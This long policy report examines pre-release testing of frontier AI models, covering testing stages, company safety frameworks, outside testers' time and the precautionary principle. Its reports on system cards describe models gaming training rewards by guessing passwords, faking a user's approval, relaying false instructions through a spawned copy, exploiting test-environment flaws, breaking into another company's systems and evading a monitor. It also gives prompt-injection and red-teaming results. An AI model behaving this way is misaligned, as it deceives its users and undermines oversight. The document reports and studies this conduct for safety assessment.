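# Testing AI Models Before Release: What It Requires and the Case for It

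## What testing before release means

Testing before release means examining an AI model for dangers before its developer lets outsiders use it. Other industries have long done similar testing: carmakers crash their cars, toy makers look for parts that could choke a child, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly uses this comparison to show its limits. Unlike a car that is still in the factory, a powerful model can harm the public while its developer is still working on it.

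This report covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. One such model may write software, answer questions about viruses and operate a computer, so it has no single intended use to test for. Release means making the model available outside the company that developed it, whether to selected customers or to everyone.

People disagree about how much a developer should have to show before releasing a model, and much of this disagreement is about timing. It therefore helps to know how a model is made and what its developer can still change at each step.

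### From the training run to the published weights

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Before that run starts there is no model to test, so the evidence is a forecast from earlier models. But developers can still change the size of the run and the data that goes into it, including by removing dangerous knowledge, or decide not to do the run at all. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends thinking through the threats in advance when a team expects a big jump in ability.

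During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. These are the earliest versions anyone can test, usually with a quick automated comparison against older models. If the scores jump in a worrying area, the developer can investigate, tighten security for the rest of the run, restrict which employees have access, or stop the run.

A half-trained model follows instructions badly, so it may score low on a task it has the ability to do. Researchers have made some progress on this problem. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model, from five stages of pretraining, on tasks built from real software bugs. The method distinguished the stages and showed which working habits had improved.

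A reassuring score halfway through training can justify continuing, but it can't replace a test of the finished model. *No Second Run* (2026) gave checkpoints a little extra training before testing them, and found that the raw scores did not fully capture how much later training would bring out. Its separate comparison of different models showed that scores mostly rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of later training data. The slope of that line is the number of points a model gains for each tenfold increase in data. If two models have the same score today but slopes of 3 and 6, a hundredfold increase in data would raise their scores by 6 and 12 points.

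Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers train it on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, testing as they go until the results satisfy them. They also build a system around the model, with filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it search the web or run programs. At this stage, developers can still change the model's behavior quite easily with more training or better filters. Removing what it learned in pretraining is harder. They can start again, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

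Most of the serious testing happens around this point. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to making a weapon, for example, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings look bad.

A company's staff may use a model well before its release, or even if it is never released. Whether a test can wait until after this internal use begins depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide access, so the developer can test for it close to release. A model that acts on its own, deceives its testers, or would be valuable to a capable thief is a problem as soon as it exists. METR notes that stopping internal use doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights are still on a server.

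During internal use, the developer can still change security, staff access and monitoring. Monitoring does catch problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and safeguards published with the release, describes rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks while staff were using it. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored, and each time the aim was to finish the user's task. Testing is also a form of internal use, with the same hazards. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing and without a human directing them.

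The developer may next choose a limited release, which gives access to hired attackers, trusted partners or a small set of customers, often with caps on how much they can use. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models first to a small number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. A limited release lets the developer watch what a few users do, fix the problems they find, and cut off their access.

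In a general release anyone can use the model, but the weights usually stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can't take back what the model has already given people. A developer can also use limited and general release at the same time. Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. A test result therefore applies to a model with the particular protections it was tested with.

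Publishing a model's weights is different because it cannot be undone, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and train its safeguards away. Even training the model for something harmless sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. The framework concludes that the test-result thresholds that trigger a halt or extra protection should be lower for open weights. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own models. The framework adds, however, that the largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that the misuse risk lies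 mainly with well-resourced groups.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures the most a model can do, including harmful things. Testers bring out the model's full ability with prompting, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. They often test a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for an inability. In an uplift trial, which is one kind of capability test, testers might give biology novices a harmless stand-in for one step in engineering a pathogen, let half of them use the model and the other half only ordinary online resources, and compare how many succeed.

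A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and access limits stop harmful use. One simple test is to hire skilled people, give them a week to try to trick the model into explaining something it shouldn't, and count how often they succeed. Attacking a model this way to find its failures is called red teaming.

An alignment test checks whether the model acts as its developer intends when it could do otherwise. Testers might give it a programming task with a broken permission check and watch whether it stops and reports the fault or continues past the check.

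No single kind of test is enough to decide whether to release a model. Based on capability tests, for example, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. On that result alone, nobody should release it. Anthropic nevertheless judges the remaining risk of catastrophe in this area to be low, though not negligible, because of filters, access controls and other protections around the model. Readers need the safeguard tests to assess whether that judgement is sound.

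Safeguard tests alone are no better, because they don't measure how much a model knows. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests may have a great deal of dangerous knowledge or none at all, and the 5% it doesn't refuse matters only if it has that knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for reporting results both with and without safeguards. Its worked example sets one threshold at 60% accuracy on chemistry questions and another at 20% compliance with harmful requests. The paper acknowledges that both thresholds are arbitrary, but they illustrate why the model to worry about is the one that exceeds both.

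Neither test covers a model that misbehaves without being asked to. Misuse filters screen for bad requests, and the Hugging Face breach happened without one. A model could refuse every weapons question and still break into another company's computers while carrying out an innocent assignment. Of these tests, only an alignment test checks for this. It can't replace the others, though, because a model that behaves perfectly for its developer will behave quite differently for a thief who has retrained it.

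### What a testing rule has to settle

After a test produces a result, somebody has to decide what to do with it. Standard risk management treats these as separate steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates the analysis of a risk from the later judgement of whether it is acceptable, and puts the criteria for that judgement before both. Anyone who writes a rule about testing, whether a company or a parliament, has to make four choices.

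Either the developer or outsiders can test a model before release. Most frontier developers have testing teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also bring in outside experts. A government body could do the testing too. Outsiders have less reason to hope for a good result, but they depend on the developer for access, especially to the version of the model without safeguards.

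Testing rules also differ in what the developer must show. The lightest requires only that it ran some tests and recorded the results. A stricter rule requires that the model fall below a threshold, a level of capability fixed in advance at which stronger protections or a halt become compulsory. Stricter still is a requirement for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. The choice of rule also determines the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. If the tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the developer can still release the model under a light rule but must wait if a safety case is required.

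Someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically give a designated person or group the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the risk that remains. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism outside companies for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

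The last part of testing is deciding what to do if the model fails. The developer might add protections and test again, release the model to fewer people, or stop. Many companies have published safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as one element these frameworks share. Unless a law backs these conditions, they are promises that only the company itself enforces.

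Voluntary testing, duties to publish and approval before sale are three different sets of answers:

| | Who tests | What the developer must show | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer and anyone it invites | Whatever it has promised | The developer | Whatever it has promised |
| Duty to publish | Usually the developer | That it has disclosed its rules and results | The developer | A penalty for failing to disclose, none for a bad result |
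| Approval before sale | The developer, an outside body or the regulator | That the model is acceptably safe | A public authority | No release until the authority is satisfied |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) belongs in the middle row. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how the state is implementing the law a year after it passed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before sale, and some Trump administration officials talked publicly in 2026 of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

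By contrast, the order that President Trump signed that June set up a voluntary scheme, at least on paper, which puts it in the top row of the table. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and it rules out reading this as a mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, which would put it in the bottom row. The GPT-5.6 episode gives this argument some support, since OpenAI limited that release under pressure from the administration and made clear that it did not want the practice to become the long-term default. Placing a scheme in the table therefore requires knowing what happens to a company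 that declines to take part.

There are three competing views on testing before release. Supporters of evidence before release think a developer should show that a frontier model is acceptably safe before giving outsiders access, even if scientists have not yet settled how large the danger is. Supporters of staged release think developers learn most about a model from real use, and should widen access step by step while correcting problems. A third group, which includes METR, thinks a check at release comes too late, because a model can be stolen, misused by insiders or cause harm through its own actions before then. This group wants tests and protections much earlier, even if testing before release is still necessary. The three groups disagree about whether tests can find the dangers that matter and whether a government should be able to hold back a release.

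## How the leading developers test their models now

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it published a system card of more than 200 pages, detailed enough for readers to follow one model from training to release. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so readers mainly rely on the company's account of its own product.

Anthropic mostly tested Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn what the public would get.

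### Testing during training

Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final judgement on both the finished model and the trend across the earlier checkpoints. The weapons experts generally worked with an early checkpoint of the "helpful-only" version, Anthropic's term for the model without safeguards.

This version was an imperfect stand-in for the released model. It still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse. If so, the experts' ratings would understate the released model's danger. Anthropic accepts that this modestly lowers its confidence.

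A different problem came from reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Some exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, so it could earn the reward by guessing one. Staff noticed this early in the run by reading transcripts. They then built a new test from exercises that didn't have the fault. Every production Claude model, including Mythos 5.1, tried to get in by guessing on 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious workarounds on about 20%.

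An audit then found that around half of the computer-use exercises rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic had checked exercises like these before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the cheats. It removed the faulty exercises from future training runs, which should help the next model, but Mythos 5.1 went to customers with the habit of guessing. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the guessing but not its cause.

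### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for these weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower one. A model crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In September, it was unresolved whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher one.

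In automated tests, Anthropic reports that its model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where it counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology test that uses images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Neither the 0.80 mark nor the expert average is a threshold in the policy. Anthropic takes scores above these marks seriously and considers them alongside the other evidence.

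Small differences between models on these tests mean very little. Of the earlier models, Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the current version of the image test, but Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the previous version. Anthropic also plans to retire a test on evading DNA suppliers' safety screening because it doubts that a good score predicts real-world success. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets on that test.

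For the higher threshold, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied unpublished data. Dyno had given one of these tests, on designing biological sequences, to 57 people from the top of the American job market. Mythos 5.1's average score on each of the test's two parts was higher than the scores of three quarters of them. One of its eight attempts at predicting how sequences would perform beat the best human score.

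Specialists who worked with the model were less impressed than these expert-level scores would suggest. Anthropic asked them to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, this disagreement may reflect differences between the raters as much as the model's ability. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

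Another exercise used a defensive task to test whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams that included plant-disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the rest, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

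The crop exercise is about as close as the card comes to measuring uplift. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods but gives no separate results for them. All five teams had the model, so the only evidence of what they could have done without it is their own opinion. A comparison group without the model would have been much more convincing.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold because of weaknesses in the model's judgement. The model rarely proposed ideas that experts thought were new. It went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, occasionally misreported the conclusions of real papers, and presented guesses as firm estimates. Users tended to miss these errors and carry them forward unless they knew how to challenge the model.

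That reasoning is plausible, but it gives no number for the threshold, so an outsider can't tell which result would have put the model over it. The same problem came up with version 5.2, which followed on 9 November with the same split between Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model stays below the higher threshold, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and asks what kind of higher score would have changed the answer.

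In the latest expert exercise, which tested version 5.2, 13 of 16 participants on one scenario and 14 of 16 on another thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. But the plans still wouldn't work, as none has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic hasn't explained how it would weigh the time saved against feasibility if those scores began to rise.

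### Cyber capability and safeguards

Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers. A model in the lower tier gives real help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. A model in the upper tier runs whole operations by itself and develops new attack methods.

Anthropic turned off Mythos 5.1's safeguards and tested whether it could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an older version of Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic kept the model in the lower tier because it had not seen new offensive methods, but acknowledged that the model was getting closer to the upper tier. The Firefox test can add little more to that judgement, because a better model could succeed in at most five more attempts.

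Anthropic tries to keep this ability from the public. A first filter screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a second filter, which can help block it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives a would-be hacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

Outside companies tried to break these safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one with the help of a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours is only about two weeks of one person's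 work, so its test provides decent evidence about casual attackers but less about patient ones.

The results also depend heavily on the attacker. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a file. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against Fable 5.1 on a single try 0.1% of the time. But a newer automated attacker, which had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded on 56.87% of its attempts. It succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. An extra filter cut its success rate to 12.80%.

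Without that extra filter, every successful attack came after the cyber safeguard had handed the conversation to Opus 4.8. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against one danger had exposed users to another by switching them to a less robust model. Anthropic reasonably considers this attacker far better prepared than a real one would be, but testing the model and the filter separately would not have revealed the problem.

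How the model handles ordinary harmful requests also depends on the setup. Without added instructions, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, somewhat less often than Opus 5 did. In Anthropic's own app, which gives the model written safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. A business that builds its own product on the model may not start with the higher rate.

### Alignment tests and internal use

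Anthropic tests alignment by having one AI model investigate another. The investigator, usually Mythos 5 or its helpful-only version, works from a list of about 2,100 scenarios. It plays the part of users, sets up tools and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 then judges the transcripts on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions for each model.

The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to believe people who claimed, without proof, that they had permission for something harmful, but it ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models.

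Anthropic lists several weak spots in this audit, including very long tasks, teams of AI agents, languages other than English, and tasks that a model can't complete without breaking out of its test environment. Using one Claude model to judge another is also a concern. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when testers told it that Claude had written them. Mythos 5 was the judge in this audit, but the finding is a reason to be careful about using Mythos 5.1 as the judge in the next one.

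Monitoring during internal use picked up rare workarounds, some of them brazen. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In another, one copy of the model refused to post a review without a direct order from a person. The model then started a new copy and gave it an instruction falsely attributed to the user. Another safeguard blocked that attempt.

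The audit and the monitoring still missed an incident that an outside partner found. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the partner's test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model didn't hide what it did and changed nothing outside the test. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught this incident and other recent ones in cyber testing that had already become public.

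Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal chat channels and asked it whether a draft of the alignment results was fair. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but covered two other awkward observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe them and considered them less worrying than the file incident. Readers know about the two observations only because of this review, though it does not replace an independent reviewer.

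### Why the alignment rating moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes a periodic assessment of all its models together. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), presents its case on alignment as a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the faults Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The system card for each new model updates the claims that have changed.

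In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It did so because the public incidents in cyber testing had made it less certain, not because a model had failed a particular test. Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it chose to be cautious.

Earlier documents make the change harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that the alignment risk remained "low". In July, it wrote in the card for Opus 5 that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". If the label for the same model can differ between documents, a one-step change in the label is weak evidence of how much the risk itself has changed.

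Mythos 5.1's results cast the most doubt on the claim about covert action. On one test of carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor, it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April. Against the monitor used at the time, Mythos Preview went unnoticed up to 15% of the time. Anthropic has since strengthened the monitor, and against the newer version Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed 13.9% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and 22% with it off. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview was. Of the two Mythos 5.1 rates, only the 13.9% supports that judgment, though Fable 5.1's users can't switch the reasoning off.

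Anthropic has kept the rating at "low" since then, including for Opus 5.5 later in September, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating for Mythos 5.2. However, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which complicates this assessment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share of audit transcripts with signs of this recognition affecting the model's choices rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

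### AI research and the decision to release

Anthropic has another threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress in the field. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

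Anthropic's main evidence on Mythos 5.1 was the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It measures its own pace of progress, but these measurements lag behind the progress itself, and it redacts many of the figures from the public report.

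METR, an outside evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, but relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In three tests that METR ran itself, the model generally outperformed public models, but remained below expert level on the two that needed the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, but METR did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed the company's threshold.

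By November this had become the most disputed of Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz objects to the decision that version 5.2 had not crossed it, citing a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. Anthropic looks for a doubling, which is just above the central estimate and well below the upper one. With a range that wide, the answer depends largely on who has the burden of proof, and Anthropic's rules let the company carry on unless it concludes that the threshold has been crossed.

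Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, and the tests mainly affected how it did so. It kept the wider biology restrictions it had introduced for Mythos 5 and set the cyber filters so cautiously that they block some harmless work. Test results can also lead to a narrower release, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April. Anthropic considers outside testers' findings but makes these decisions itself.

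### How long outside testers get

Outside testers found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed, so the time they have with a model matters. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers had made public up to April 2026. The list is a useful guide, but an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. The table adds METR's work on Mythos 5.1, taken from the system card. The testers are METR, government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

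| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before release |
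| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
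| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The entries aren't strictly comparable because some count days of access and others count days of work. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, one in working days and the other in weeks. Developers also don't disclose the testing time for many models. For Google, miclchen found only a statement that outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 for "a number of weeks".

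Even so, the testing periods in the table have not grown steadily longer. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and none of these periods clearly reaches that. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 come to about 15 business days.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had little time to test Opus 4.6 before its release. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop its experiments, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. A model's list of testers can therefore include Apollo even if Apollo reached no conclusion about the model.

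### The rules at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also set thresholds, test against them and make the final decision themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

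GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability. Under the 2025 definition, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Because of this rating, OpenAI must also protect the model before release, when only its own staff and systems are using it.

Anthropic defines its upper cyber tier similarly, but it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier and saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive methods. The two companies don't use a common test for these ratings, so a buyer who compares the labels can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the companies' rules.

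Google DeepMind applies its Frontier Safety Framework to its Gemini models. The September 2025 version sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation of people, and takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Google uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, Google's staff must write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before release.

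All three companies have changed their rules, loosening some and tightening others. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google added its level for harmful manipulation that year and extended safety cases to some large-scale internal use. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, but committed to regular risk reports. By August, it had revised its thresholds for automated research and new weapons. A company that writes its own thresholds can move them as its models approach them, so a reader needs to know which version of the rules applied to a given release.

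Developers that publish their weights face an additional difficulty because people can download the model and run it without the developer's external safeguards. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when combined with an external risk control system. The moderate rating is the relevant one for anyone who runs the model without that system.

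*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

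These scores measure what companies had written down before the changes of 2026. A company may test more or less carefully than its framework suggests. But the missing numbers match what happened with Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic published scores to two decimal places but settled the most important question by judgement.

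## The case for requiring evidence of safety before release

When test results don't settle the most important question and people have to use judgement, as with Mythos 5.1, the developer currently tends to get the benefit of the doubt. Supporters of requiring evidence before release want to give it to the public instead. They think anyone who exposes other people to a possibly grave danger should first produce evidence that the risk is acceptable, and that critics shouldn't have to prove the danger.

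Supporters of the requirement argue partly from fairness, since the developer chose to build the model and earns money from it, while most of the people at risk had no say. The developer also has the model, the specialists and the computers, so it can produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else. A rule that allows every release unless someone proves the model dangerous rewards bad testing. An outside tester who finds nothing in a week hasn't shown that the model is safe, but under that rule the release goes ahead anyway.

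Requiring evidence of safety before release is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and counts at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of it. These versions differ a great deal, and much of the disagreement over the principle comes from people using one name for three separate claims.

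### Three claims under one name

The most modest claim is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments agreed to this in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". The principle does not specify what to do or who should do it, and any measure still has to be worth its cost.

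SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records a stronger claim, that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to carry out an activity and not to the public. The 32 people who made this declaration included scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators, and they met in Wisconsin at a conference convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group. They objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had harmed them.

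The strongest claim is that nobody may start an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The United Nations came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which Sunstein quotes: where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, treats the requirement to show safety first as the most stringent form of the precautionary principle and gives the licensing of new drugs and nuclear power plants as examples.

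Applied to frontier models, the claims support different duties:

| Claim | Duty it supports | If the tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty does not excuse inaction | Test the model before release and report the results | The government may require more protection, but doesn't have to |
| The developer bears the burden of proof | Produce the tests and argue from them that the risk is acceptable | The developer has not made its case, and the rule must state what follows |
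| No release until the model is shown to be safe | Obtain approval first | No release |

The case for mandatory testing needs only the Rio Declaration's principle that uncertainty about a serious threat is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Testing is how people would find out whether frontier models are dangerous enough to need a testing duty. The usual objection is that nobody has shown they are, but accepting it would prevent the testing that could provide the missing evidence.

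The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health already lets a country restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The country must then look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission also counts paying for research as a precautionary measure, so in its view a government can act on the principle without banning anything.

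A ban by default depends on the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which many people who defend precaution don't accept. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or for reversing the burden of proof. The European Commission allows a reversed burden case by case but refuses to make it a general rule. Anyone who wants licences for AI models therefore needs more than an appeal to the precautionary principle. Likewise, critics who show that bans are foolish still need a separate argument against testing.

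Supporters of required testing would have a stronger case if states already had a legal duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal paper from 2025, argues for such a duty, noting that precaution has spread from environmental protection to potentially dangerous technologies in general. The European Commission already considered precaution a general principle of international law in 2000, but the United States did not. Sunstein quotes an American official who, in 2002, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Since the leading American developers answer mainly to American law, supporters have to show that testing is worthwhile.

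### When testing is worth the delay

Suppose that a model has some chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe if its developer releases it untested. Call the harm *H*, the share of that harm that testing would avert *s*, and the cost of the delay *C*. On average, testing saves *p* × *s* × *H*. It pays when this exceeds *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *H*).

Say the delay costs $5 billion, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and testing averts 30% of the harm, because it sometimes finds the problem and the developer then fixes it. The tests would save $300 billion if the catastrophe were otherwise certain. Five divided by 300 is about 1.7%, so testing pays if the chance of catastrophe is higher than roughly one in sixty. These numbers are only an illustration, and the answer moves a lot when they change:

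| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Delay costs $1 billion | 0.3% |
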